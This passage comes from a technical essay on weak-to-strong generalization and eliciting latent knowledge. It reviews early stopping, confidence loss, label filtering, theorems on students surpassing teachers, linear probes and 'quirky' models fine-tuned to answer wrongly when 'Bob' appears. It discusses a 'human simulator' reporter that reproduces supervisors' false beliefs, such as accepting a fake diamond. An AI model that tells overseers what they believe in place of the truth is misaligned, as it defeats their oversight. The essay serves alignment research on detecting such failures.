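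Developers could instead use easy questions whose answers they know, but they would have to assume that the best checkpoint for easy questions is also the best for hard ones. In the table, that assumption fails if the easy questions are the 70 that the supervisor answers correctly, because the late checkpoint wins again, by 67 to 65. Easy questions help only if the supervisor gets some of them wrong. Developers could create such cases, for example by staging a theft that the labellers don't know about, but they would then have to assume that the staged deception resembles the real one.

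Some evidence shows how far easy cases represent hard ones, but it concerns training, not choosing a checkpoint. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. On average, this helped the models solve more test puzzles, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did about the same as without fine-tuning or slightly worse. In preliminary tests on language tasks, training on the questions that GPT-4 ranked as easiest worked better. However, GPT-4 tended to rank longer questions as harder, and the extra context may make those questions easier for small models.

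A third option is to find a good number of training steps on tasks with known answers and use the same number on the new task. This requires no true labels for the new task, but accuracy has to peak at about the same time on both. The experiments give reasons to doubt that it will. In reward modelling, students close to their supervisor in size did best with the full epoch, while students with a large size gap did best with much less training. For Oh and colleagues' student, whether stopping early helped at all depended on the amount of data. The structure of the supervisor's errors also affects how quickly a student learns them. Developers would therefore have to match the tasks in all these respects, and they may not know what errors the supervisor makes on the new task.

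Burns and colleagues chose the settings of their own methods in a similar way, tuning them only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 language datasets before applying them to the full GPT-4 model and the other datasets. While developing the methods, they checked results against true labels many times. Their results are therefore evidence that some settings carry over between ordinary language tasks, but not that settings carry over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

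### Making the stopping point matter less

Instead of looking for the best moment to stop, developers can change the training so that a late stop does less harm. Burns and colleagues tried this with a *confidence loss*, which encourages the student to keep its own answer when it disagrees with the supervisor. For a yes-or-no question, the student trains towards this target:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + α × student's own answer

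The student's own answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", with the cut-off set so that half of each batch counts as "yes". If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student answers "yes", and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training then pushes the student towards "yes" although the supervisor leans towards "no". The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first 20% of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

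The labels thus influence the student most at the start of training, when it learns from them what the task is. Later, the student's existing answers count for more, and the labels are less likely to change them. In this respect, the confidence loss resembles a gradual form of early stopping.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's answers matched the true labels more often than the labels it had trained on.

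The confidence loss also made the timing less important. For large gaps between supervisor and student, an ideal stop had gained about 15 points of PGR over a stop chosen with weak labels. With the confidence loss, it gained only about 5. (This 15-point gain is for large gaps only and is measured against weak-label stopping, so it is not the same as the 15-point gain over the end of training across all pairs.)

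The method relies on the student being right more often than the supervisor when the two disagree. If the student already predicts the supervisor's answers by the time α has risen, the method reinforces those predictions. The cut-off also requires developers to know roughly how many answers should be "yes", and Burns and colleagues consider this balancing practical only for classification with few classes.

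Another approach is to remove wrong labels before training. In the Bayesian analogy, this removes evidence for the supervisor's heuristics, whereas a penalty strengthens the prior against them. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method that learns when to trust the supervisor and filters the weak labels accordingly. On general-knowledge questions, mathematical problems and chess puzzles, students trained on the filtered labels performed nearly as well as students trained on true labels, and sometimes better.

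Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, use a simpler filter for mathematics. The supervisor answers each question ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the weak label. The share of the ten attempts that gave this answer serves as a measure of confidence, and the student trains only on questions where it reaches a chosen threshold. They tested this with Llama 3 and DeepSeek models on two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (harder ones). The supervisors had 7 or 8 billion parameters and the students 67 or 70 billion. After two epochs, the PGR was as follows:

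| Confidence required | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 7% | 36% | 51% | 66% |
| 30% | 82% | 36% | 74% | 120% |
| 50% | 75% | 66% | 78% | 76% |
| 70% | 99% | 113% | 83% | 61% |
| 90% | 96% | 94% | 73% | 7% |

Filtering often helped a lot, which suggests that the wrong labels caused much of the harm. But Shi and colleagues compare only finished models, so their results don't show whether stopping earlier would have helped as much. Some of the PGR values are also sensitive to small differences. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the supervisor and ceiling accuracies are only 5.6 points apart, so one point of accuracy changes PGR by 18 points. The MATH results come from 500 test questions, and DeepSeek's PGR fell from 120% to 99% when Shi and colleagues used a larger test set.

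A strict filter also removes hard questions, because the supervisor is less confident on them. On a five-level scale, raising the threshold reduced the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66. Shi and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They had the newly trained student answer the discarded questions, added its confident answers to the training set, and trained a fresh copy of the strong model on the enlarged set. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the second stage raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.5%.

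However, developers must choose how strongly to filter, just as they must choose when to stop training. A threshold of 70% was the best of those tried for Llama 3 on MATH, but for DeepSeek on the same benchmark it was slightly worse than no filter. Shi and colleagues' headline results use the thresholds with the highest test accuracy, which they could identify only because they had the true answers. They leave the automatic choice of a threshold to future research.

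## When does theory say that a restricted student beats its teacher?

In the least-squares example, early stopping helped because the truth lay along a strong component of the student's features and the supervisor's mistakes lay along a weak one. Theorists have proved that in several simplified models, a student can surpass its supervisor, usually called the teacher. In these models, a restriction such as a limit on training time or on the number of labels lets the student learn the main directions of the teacher's answers while filtering out errors in the minor ones. The models differ in why the teacher makes mistakes, and this largely determines whether the theorems apply to human supervisors.

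### An example with two directions

Suppose that there are two uncorrelated features with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, so that the first typically takes values ten times as large as the second. A model is a pair of weights, one for each feature. Its error, the mean squared difference between its answers and the true ones, is

error = 1 × (error in first weight)² + 0.01 × (error in second weight)²

The student starts with both weights at zero and trains on the teacher's answers to unlimited questions, taking 10 steps with a step size of 0.5. It learns 99.9% of the teacher's first weight and 4.9% of the second, according to the shrinkage formula for early stopping.

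| | Teacher's mistake in the weak direction | Teacher's mistake in the strong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Teacher | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| Student after 10 steps | (0.999, 0.024) | (0.4995, 0.049) |
| Teacher's error | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Student's error | 0.000007 | 0.259 |

In the first case, the student's error is about 360 times smaller than the teacher's, because the student has copied the correct weight and very little of the mistaken one. Longer training removes this advantage. After 1,000 steps, the student has learned 99% of the mistaken weight, and its error has risen to 0.00247.

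In the second case, the student copies nearly all of the mistake and only a twentieth of the truth, so the same restriction makes it slightly worse than the teacher. This example is extreme because the truth contributes so little that answering zero to every question would give an error of only 0.01. But the student also does worse in a less extreme example, where the truth is (1, 1), the teacher is (0.8, 1), and always answering zero gives an error of 1.01. The teacher's error is 0.04, and the student's is 0.049 after 10 steps. Stopping at a different time can't bring the student's error below 0.04, because its first weight never exceeds 0.8.

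This illustration uses convenient numbers and doesn't show where a supervisor's mistakes lie in the features of a real language model.

### Teachers that are too small

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the output weights. The teacher and student differ only in width, the number of units in the first layer. The teacher trains on true labels until it is as accurate as its width allows, so all its mistakes come from its small size. The wider student starts with output weights of zero and trains on the teacher's answers. Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student can become more accurate than the teacher, so weak-to-strong generalization requires neither pretraining nor a large language model.

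Their student has to stop early because, as Oh and colleagues point out, it trains on the teacher's answers across the whole distribution of questions rather than on a finite sample. If training continued, the student would eventually reproduce the teacher.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive formulas for how much such a student gains. They take the student to be infinitely wide. By time t, it has learned a share 1 − e^(−λt) of each component of the teacher's answers, where λ is the component's eigenvalue. This is the shrinkage formula in the limit of very small steps. The teacher's width sets a threshold ν, chosen so that about as many eigenvalues lie above it as the teacher has units. If the true answers vary along a single component, and their mean square is scaled to 1, then

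teacher's error = ν / (λ + ν)

For a component whose eigenvalue is ten times the threshold, the teacher's error is 1/11, or 9.1%. If we averaged the answers of all possible teachers of that width, the error would be (1/11)², or 0.8%. The rest of the error varies with the teacher's random units and lies largely in components near the threshold, which the student learns late because their eigenvalues are small.

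Oliveira and Paquette divide the student's expected error in the same way:

student's error = error of the average student + variation between students

During training, the first term falls as the student learns the truth, while the second rises as the student copies the mistakes of its particular teacher. Early stopping helps if the first term becomes small before the second grows.

The first term also limits the gain. On this scale, the student's error is never lower than the square of the teacher's, whatever the stopping time, so a teacher with an error of 0.01 could have a student with an error of 0.0001 at best. Medvedev and colleagues had already proved a corresponding limit for actual random networks. Oliveira and Paquette find that the best student comes within a constant factor of the limit if the network uses the common ReLU activation and the truth is a single spherical harmonic,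 the sphere's counterpart to a sine wave. They assume, but have not proved, that real networks behave as their formulas for Gaussian features predict, though their simulations agree closely with the formulas.

If the truth has several components, there may be no single stopping time that suits them all. The student may need long training to learn a small, rapidly varying part, and by then it may be copying the teacher's mistakes about the large, slowly varying part. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the teacher's error shrinks like 1/d³ as the input dimension d grows, and the best student's error shrinks like 1/d⁵, although the general limit would allow 1/d⁶. In another example, the teacher is too narrow to represent the small part, and the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at most a constant factor.

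In these models, most of the error that early stopping removes comes from the random units the teacher happened to have, and it lies in components weaker than the truth. The odd mistakes of one small language model may be similar. But if most people share a false belief, replacing one labeller with another does not remove it, so it adds to the error of the average student. If the student also represents the belief in a strong component, it learns the belief early in training. Such a supervisor does not meet the assumption, so stopping early would offer no protection.

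### Teachers that have learned from too little data

A teacher may also be wrong because its own training examples were few or noisy. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyse linear regression in which teacher and student each see every training example once. A model that starts with step size γ and trains on N examples learns mainly the components whose eigenvalues exceed

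2 × ln N × log₂ N / (γN)

and leaves weaker ones almost untouched. If γ is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.245 for 10,000 examples and 0.0055 for a million. Limiting the number of examples therefore has much the same effect as stopping early.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the student can filter out noise that the teacher picked up during training and recover what the teacher would have learned under ideal conditions. This filtering does not correct mistakes that an ideally trained teacher would still make. A settled human misconception is probably such a mistake, because the person would keep it after seeing many more examples of the same kind. If the student represents the misconception well, nothing would lead the student to filter it out as noise.

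*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that a student can filter out noise without stopping early. In its first model, teacher and student use the same features and training rule, and both train to convergence without a penalty. The student is restricted only by the number of questions that the teacher labels for it. If there are fewer labels than weights, many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and the student ends up with the set whose sum of squares is smallest. This solution is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so with few inputs it cannot match the teacher in every direction.

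The two-direction example shows how this can help. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0), the teacher's weights are (1, 0.5), and the student sees a single input with feature values (1, 0.1). The teacher's answer is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.05. The smallest weights that give this answer are about (1.04, 0.10). Their error is 0.0017, compared with 0.0025 for the teacher. If the student also sees a second input pointing in a different direction, the two labels determine both weights, and the student copies the teacher exactly.

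However, an unlucky input can do harm. If the single input is (0.1, 0.1), the student's weights become (0.75, 0.75) and its error becomes 0.068. The theorems concern the average error over many possible inputs, which usually have far more than two features.

The student needs enough labels to learn the truth, but not so many that it also learns the teacher's noise. The range of label counts in which it beats its teacher on average depends on the noise and on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. If they follow a power law with an exponent of at most 2, the student improves on the teacher at any number of labels below the number of weights. If they fall faster, it improves only in part of that range, and that part is sometimes two separate intervals.

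The paper's second model gives the student more random features than the teacher. The filtering then comes from whichever is scarcer, the number of labels or the student's width. If labels are scarcer, adding too many removes the gain, as before. If width is scarcer, the student has to be wider than a certain threshold to improve on its teacher, and more labels help by reducing the random error in what it learns.

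*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves a more extreme result for yes-or-no questions. The student also fits every weak label, including the wrong ones, and it could represent the teacher's rule exactly. In some settings, as the amount of data grows, the teacher's accuracy approaches 50%, no better than guessing, while the student's approaches 100% if it receives enough of the teacher's labels. Benign overfitting means that a model fits errors in its training data without much harm to its answers on new questions.

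This is possible because almost random labels can still carry some information. A teacher whose learned direction has a correlation of 0.1 with the true one answers about 53% of questions correctly. The rest of its learned direction consists of small errors in many other features. In the student's features, the true direction is one of a few with large eigenvalues. Wu and Sahai's formulas allow, for example, 10,000 features of which 10 have an eigenvalue of 100 and the others an eigenvalue of about 0.9. Training from zero favours the directions with large eigenvalues, so the small correct part of the teacher's rule grows relative to the many small errors. The student's features also give the true direction more weight than the teacher's do, which is not the case in the first active-bottleneck model. This difference may be why more labels help here.

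These two papers rely on similar kinds of error. The active-bottleneck teacher errs because its labels are noisy and its data is limited. Wu and Sahai assume that the truth lies along one of the student's strongest directions, and their proof requires the teacher's errors to be spread thinly over many other directions. If "what a person would say" were one of the strong directions instead, and the labels followed it, then by the same reasoning the student would learn to predict the person, and more labels would only improve those predictions. A supervisor whose beliefs the student represents well violates this assumption too.

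### Teachers that miss a cue

In the models so far, training adjusts only the weights on fixed features. Oh and colleagues let the student learn its features, using their synthetic data with easy and hard signals. Their linear teacher is no better than chance on examples with only hard signals, but it is nearly always right on mixed examples, which contain one signal of each kind.

They prove that when the student has plenty of data, early stopping is enough for it to beat its teacher. At a certain early step in training, the student predicts the true label of every training example, including those the teacher mislabelled, and its error on new examples is close to zero.

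When data are scarcer, the student can train until it fits all the labels and still surpass the teacher. Whether it does so depends on this quantity:

n × p² × (signal strength)⁴ / ((noise level)⁴ × d)

Here n is the number of weak labels, p is the share of mixed examples, signal strength is the strength of the hard signals, and d is the number of dimensions. When the expression is above one constant, the student's error is much smaller than the teacher's. When it is below another constant, the student's error is at least 12% of the share of hard-only examples. For example, if hard-only examples make up 30% of the data, the teacher's error is about 15% and this student's error is at least 3.6%. Because p is squared, doubling the share of mixed examples helps as much as quadrupling the number of weak labels.

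In the SmartVault, a mixed example might be a theft that leaves a broken window and slightly changes a pressure sensor's reading. People notice the window and label the theft correctly, and the student learns what the sensor reading means. It could then recognise a theft that only the sensor reveals.

But in this model the easy signal, when present, always indicates the correct label, and when it is absent, the teacher's answers are right only half the time. The theorems do not cover a perfect fake diamond, where the easy signal is present but indicates the wrong label. People then consistently answer "yes", and a student that represents how the scene looks to them can predict every one of those answers. The theorems' proof also requires mixed examples to outnumber hard-only ones by a large constant factor, although Oh and colleagues' simulation used equal shares and still produced the early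 gain.

Oh and colleagues' student starts from random weights, so it has no earlier knowledge to draw out. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, add a simple form of pretraining. Their reward models add up scores for several tasks, and each score depends on one direction in the inputs. Pretraining gives the student a small subspace for each task that contains the right direction, but doesn't identify that direction within the subspace. The teacher specialises in one task and has already nearly learned that task's direction.

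The student generates its own inputs, almost all of them inside the subspace for that task, and trains on a nonlinear function of the teacher's scores. Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the neurons assigned to the task turn towards the right direction. This takes on the order of s^1.5 training steps, ignoring logarithms, where s is the dimension of the subspace. With 10,000 input dimensions and a 100-dimensional subspace, that is about 1,000 steps, while any method without knowledge of the subspace would need on the order of 10,000 examples.

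This describes elicitation more literally than the theorems about fixed features do. The labels indicate which direction to use, but the student finds it quickly only because pretraining has already narrowed the search. Awano and Suzuki also prove that the student largely keeps what it has learned about other tasks, provided those tasks have enough neurons relative to the target task. They present this retention as a theoretical justification for early stopping. In their model, ordinary fine-tuning on inputs from all directions can overwrite the features of tasks whose directions resemble the target's.

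However, the teacher's error limits how closely the theorem can guarantee the student's neurons will align with the right direction. The student's advantage is mainly that it keeps its other abilities, so the theorem does not show that it corrects the teacher on the task being taught. The theorem also requires the teacher's error to be at most on the order of 1/√s, which is 0.1 for a 100-dimensional subspace. A supervisor with a systematic false belief about the task may well exceed this. If the teacher had instead learned a direction representing that belief, and it lay in the same subspace, the student would probably learn it just as efficiently, because it sees only the teacher's scores.

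### How much disagreement can guarantee

Another group of theorems starts from how much the finished student disagrees with its teacher. Theorists call the average disagreement the *misfit*, measured for a numerical answer by the mean squared difference. The theorems have this form:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + remainder

The student is guaranteed to beat its teacher if the remainder is smaller than the misfit. The earliest versions of this guarantee rely on geometry. They assume that the student comes as close to the teacher as its restrictions allow, and that the set of permitted students is convex, meaning that the average of any two permitted students is also permitted. If the set also contains the truth, the remainder is zero and the inequality follows from a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

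Suppose the student in the two-direction example can use only the first feature. When the truth is (1, 0) and the teacher is (1, 0.5), the closest permitted student is (1, 0). The misfit is 0.0025, equal to the teacher's error, so the student's error must be zero. When the truth is (0, 1) and the teacher is (0.5, 1), the closest permitted student is (0.5, 0) and the misfit is 0.01. With no remainder, the inequality would limit the student's error to 0.24, but the actual error is 0.26. The guarantee fails because the restriction excludes the truth. A misfit is therefore evidence of improvement only if the restricted student can represent the truth.

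*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements by averaging over the randomness in how teacher and student were trained. The remainder then vanishes if the student's answers match the average answers of all the teachers that could have led to that student, weighted by how likely each is. In the paper's ridge regression example, a large enough student approaches this average while still disagreeing with its own teacher, which suggests one reason larger students do better.

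Suppose the truth is (1, 0) and the teacher is equally likely to be (1, 0.5) or (1, −0.5). A student at (1, 0) matches the average of the two and has no error, whichever teacher it had. If the teacher is always (1, 0.5), the average is too, and a student that matches it copies the teacher, with no misfit and no gain. An early-stopped student could still do better, as the table above shows, but only because the mistake happens to lie in a weak direction, and this theorem would not guarantee the improvement.

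In general, nobody can compute the average directly, so Xu and colleagues suggest combining several teachers as a practical substitute. With human supervisors, this should cancel mistakes that people make independently, such as slips of attention. But if every supervisor would accept the same fake diamond, their average answer is still that the diamond is there.

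## Do linear probes and other small heads recover the truth?

Many theorems about early stopping assume that the student's features stay fixed, as they do for a linear probe on a frozen model. A probe is also the tightest of the three restrictions, so if making a reporter smaller makes it more likely to report the truth, the effect should be easiest to see with a probe. Some experiments train probes on a supervisor's flawed labels, while others train them on correct labels and then apply them where the model itself gives wrong answers.

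### Probes trained on weak labels

Burns and colleagues repeated their language experiments with the weights of both models frozen. They trained a linear probe on the small model, used its answers as weak labels, and trained another probe on the large model to predict them. Accuracy varied with the sizes of the two models much as it did with fine-tuning, but it was lower. A probe is also less accurate than a fine-tuned model when both train on true labels, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that probes copy more of the supervisor's mistakes.

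Since probes train quickly, the researchers used them to try out ideas. They first got good results with probes from the confidence loss and from *bootstrapping*, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for an even larger one. Simpler losses that only reward confident answers carried over less well to fine-tuning. They helped the probes in early tests, but in fine-tuning they generally did worse than the confidence loss.

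A separate experiment with images avoids pretraining leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were linear probes on two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns image features without labels. Burns and colleagues trained the probes on AlexNet's answers for 40,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on another 10,000.

| Frozen network | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling (probe on true labels) | PGR |
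|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, although DINO pretraining uses no class labels. The ceiling was 11.2 points higher with the better network, but the student scored only 3.5 points higher. It therefore recovered a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling, which gives it a lower PGR.

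The experiment has no fully fine-tuned student for comparison, so it can't show whether the simplicity of the probe helped. The probes also aren't small in absolute terms, since a linear probe from ResNet-50's 2,048 features to ImageNet's 1,000 classes needs more than 2 million weights. There is also no obvious reason why DINO's features would represent AlexNet's particular mistakes.

### When a linear head is too simple

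A probe can report the truth only if some weighted sum of the activations separates true answers from false ones. Burns and colleagues tested how nearly this holds for the final layer of their language models. They compared several ways of training, and averaged the test accuracy over a subset of their datasets:

| Training | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the pretrained model | True | 72% |
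| Fine-tuning, then a linear probe | Weak for fine-tuning, true for the probe | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | True | 82% |

Even with perfect labels, the probe on the pretrained model falls 10 points short of fine-tuning. So for most of these tasks, the final activations don't represent the best available answer in a fully linear way. A penalty that allows only linear heads would rule out that answer as well as the human simulator. The student that could use only the first feature in the two-direction example had the same problem.

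Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the gap, which is surprising because some of those labels were wrong. Burns and colleagues compare this to an earlier finding about misleading cues, that a model fine-tuned on biased labels may give very biased answers and still have a strong linear representation of the intended concept. In both cases, training seems to make the relevant distinction easier to read from the activations, even if the output layer uses it badly.

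Based on this result, they suggest that developers could first fine-tune on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then extract it with a probe-based method. But the 78% depends on training the probe on true labels. A fine-tuned student already has a linear output layer on its final activations, trained on the weak labels, so a new probe trained on the same labels would probably be similar unless the developers restricted it in some other way. The combined procedure was noticeably more accurate than fine-tuning on weak labels alone, but much of that gain presumably comes from the true labels.

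So the experiment is most useful to developers who have a few trusted labels. They could train the features on plentiful weak labels and save the trusted ones for the head, which has far fewer parameters to fit. If nobody can produce trusted labels, developers still need another reason to expect the head to recover the truth.

### How much can a head learn by itself?

A larger head can represent more complicated answers, but it can also learn things that have little to do with what the model knows. Researchers in language processing ran into this problem when they used probes to test whether a model represents grammar. If a probe labels nouns and verbs correctly, the model may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned them from its own training data.

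Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a task that a probe has to memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 as the real task. If "dog" happens to get the tag for a preposition, it keeps that tag wherever it occurs. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the *control task* its *selectivity*. The probes read the first layer of ELMo, a language model:

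| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorisation. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal.

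Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting the probes. Low rank, a small hidden layer or the right amount of weight decay made probes more selective with little loss of accuracy. Training on fewer sentences worked for probes that predict parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular method at the time, did not reliably help. For a probe with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

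Hewitt and Liang lowered the limit on training from 100,000 steps to as few as 1,500 and found that early stopping had little effect on selectivity for parts of speech. It did help nonlinear probes on a harder task, finding the word on which each word in a sentence depends. Techniques that count as complexity penalties in theory may therefore restrict a head in quite different ways.

On the harder task, the simplest probe was also the least accurate. It is linear in each of the two words it compares and reached 89.0%, while probes with one and two hidden layers reached 92.3% and 93.9%. Some of this gain may come from memorisation, but the nonlinear probes were still the most accurate after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simpler probe cannot access some information about sentence structure.

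Several papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are unnaturally easy to memorise because a word like "love" has only one tag in the control task, while in real language it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends treating accuracy and complexity as separate goals to trade off, and shows that a probe can do well on either without being informative. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

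### Measuring a head in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a number of bits. Suppose that two people both have the model's activations, but only one has the labels and wants to send them to the other. The sender can train a probe, transmit it, and then transmit whatever the receiver still needs to correct the probe's predictions:

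description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe

A label takes about 0.15 bits to encode if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 3.3 bits if the probe gives it 0.1. Adding the bits needed to describe the probe gives a sum with the same form as the penalised training loss, with both terms in bits. This sum is also close to a direct measurement of conditional description length, because the receiver already has the representations.

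One of their two methods trains a probe to minimise this sum, saving bits by storing unimportant weights imprecisely and removing unnecessary units. The other never transmits the probe. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels with a fixed code, and both people train the same probe on them. The sender uses that probe to encode the labels up to 0.2%, then both retrain it on all the labels sent so far, and they continue with larger and larger portions. If the activations make the task easy, the probe predicts well after a few examples, and most labels take very few bits to send.

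With the first method and a probe with two hidden layers, Voita and Titov obtained these results for real and random tags:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In layer 1, the accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. In layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags still take fewer bits. The second method gave similar results, with 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random tags in layer 1. Voita and Titov conclude that learning a task from few examples and learning it with a small probe both reflect how regular the relationship between activations and labels is.

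This supports part of the argument for complexity penalties. A concept that the model represents clearly takes fewer bits to extract than an arbitrary rule, so a penalty on the head's complexity can distinguish the two even when their accuracy is nearly the same. But a human simulator reproduces the supervisor's systematic mistakes, which are not arbitrary. In a test where linear probes could imitate their supervisor perfectly, Burns and colleagues found that the probes improved little on it. A probe too small to memorise random answers may still be large enough to predict a person's beliefs if the model represents them.

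Researchers could in principle use description length to compare the two reporters. They would train one probe on true answers and another on the supervisor's answers, using the same activations, and compare the bits needed to describe each probe. They should leave out the bits needed to encode the labels, because the supervisor's careless mistakes add to those bits even if the supervisor's rule is simple. If the truthful probe were shorter, a complexity penalty would favour it on that task. The comparison requires true labels, so it could test the assumption only on questions that people can already answer.

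### Probes on models that give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe still reports the truth when the model's output is false. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the models learned to accept a result if it equaled the true sum with the first digit raised by one, such as 877 for 321 + 456.

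The researchers train the probes only on prompts with Alice's name. In these prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so a probe could learn to detect either one. When the prompt has Bob's name instead, the two can differ, so the researchers can see which one the probe has learned. In the hardest test, they train the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and test it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Harder questions involve, for instance, larger numbers in arithmetic or less populous cities in geography.

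Mallen and colleagues score each probe by its *AUROC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then compute a PGR, using as the floor the score of a probe that has learned Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and as the ceiling the score of a probe trained on the truth in Alice's contexts. In the hardest test, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87.

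All seven types of probe are linear:

| Probe | PGR, Alice to Bob | PGR, Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| CRC | 66% | 54% |

A contrast pair is two copies of a question, one followed by "true" and the other by "false", or similar answers. Logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels. The difference in means is a cruder method that subtracts the average activation for false examples from the average for true ones, but it did slightly better than ordinary logistic regression in the hardest test.

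CCS looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to one, and CRC looks for the direction along which the two copies of a question differ most. Both methods need labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true", so in principle they could train on questions that nobody can answer, including Bob's hard ones. When Mallen and colleagues tried this, the PGR fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and to 36% for CRC.

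Most of the shortfall comes from probes learning the wrong direction, not from a lack of information. A probe trained on true labels in Bob's contexts recovered 98% of the performance gap, so the correct answer was almost as easy to read there as in Alice's contexts. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions recovered only three quarters of the gap.

PGR also varied widely between datasets. The best probe had a PGR of 92% on whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere but 40% on science questions. PGR means little for two of the datasets because the models hardly learned Bob's mistakes. On state and provincial capitals, for example, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, and the best probe had a PGR of −103%.

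Mallen and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the wording of the prompts and the method of fine-tuning. When they varied the wording for one of the models, the PGR of logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%, but the PGR of CCS fell from 67% to about zero. The main experiments created the quirky models with rank-8 adapters, which may have left most of the original computation intact. With full fine-tuning, the average PGR was 53%, compared with 56% with the adapters.

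### How close quirky models come to the SmartVault

The quirky models combine correct training labels with unfamiliar test cases, like the SmartVault of Christiano and colleagues but unlike the weak-to-strong experiments. The results are encouraging because the probes had no examples from Bob's contexts, yet their outputs still mostly matched the truth.

But the training labels already rule out Bob's rule. A probe that accepted 877 as the sum of 321 and 456 would incur a loss because it disagrees with Alice's labels. In the SmartVault, however, the human simulator agrees with every training label. So the experiments with quirky models show that a probe can distinguish the truth from the model's own output, but not that it would learn the truth rather than a false belief that fits the labels equally well.

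Mallen and colleagues describe a related limitation. On examples that people can check, their models answer truthfully using a process that tracks the truth. A model might instead use a single process everywhere that doesn't track the truth but gives wrong answers only where nobody can check them. Fine-tuning also rewarded their models for giving the correct answer whenever Alice's name appeared, which may have made that answer more salient.

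Probes can also be useful without identifying the truth. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then looked for unusual combinations of outputs on other questions. The best detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The detectors worked almost perfectly on most datasets where the model had learned to behave differently for Bob, and less well where it had not, which suggests that they responded to more than the change of name. In the SmartVault, an alarm from such a detector could be reason enough to reject a plan.

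### Which layer should the head read?

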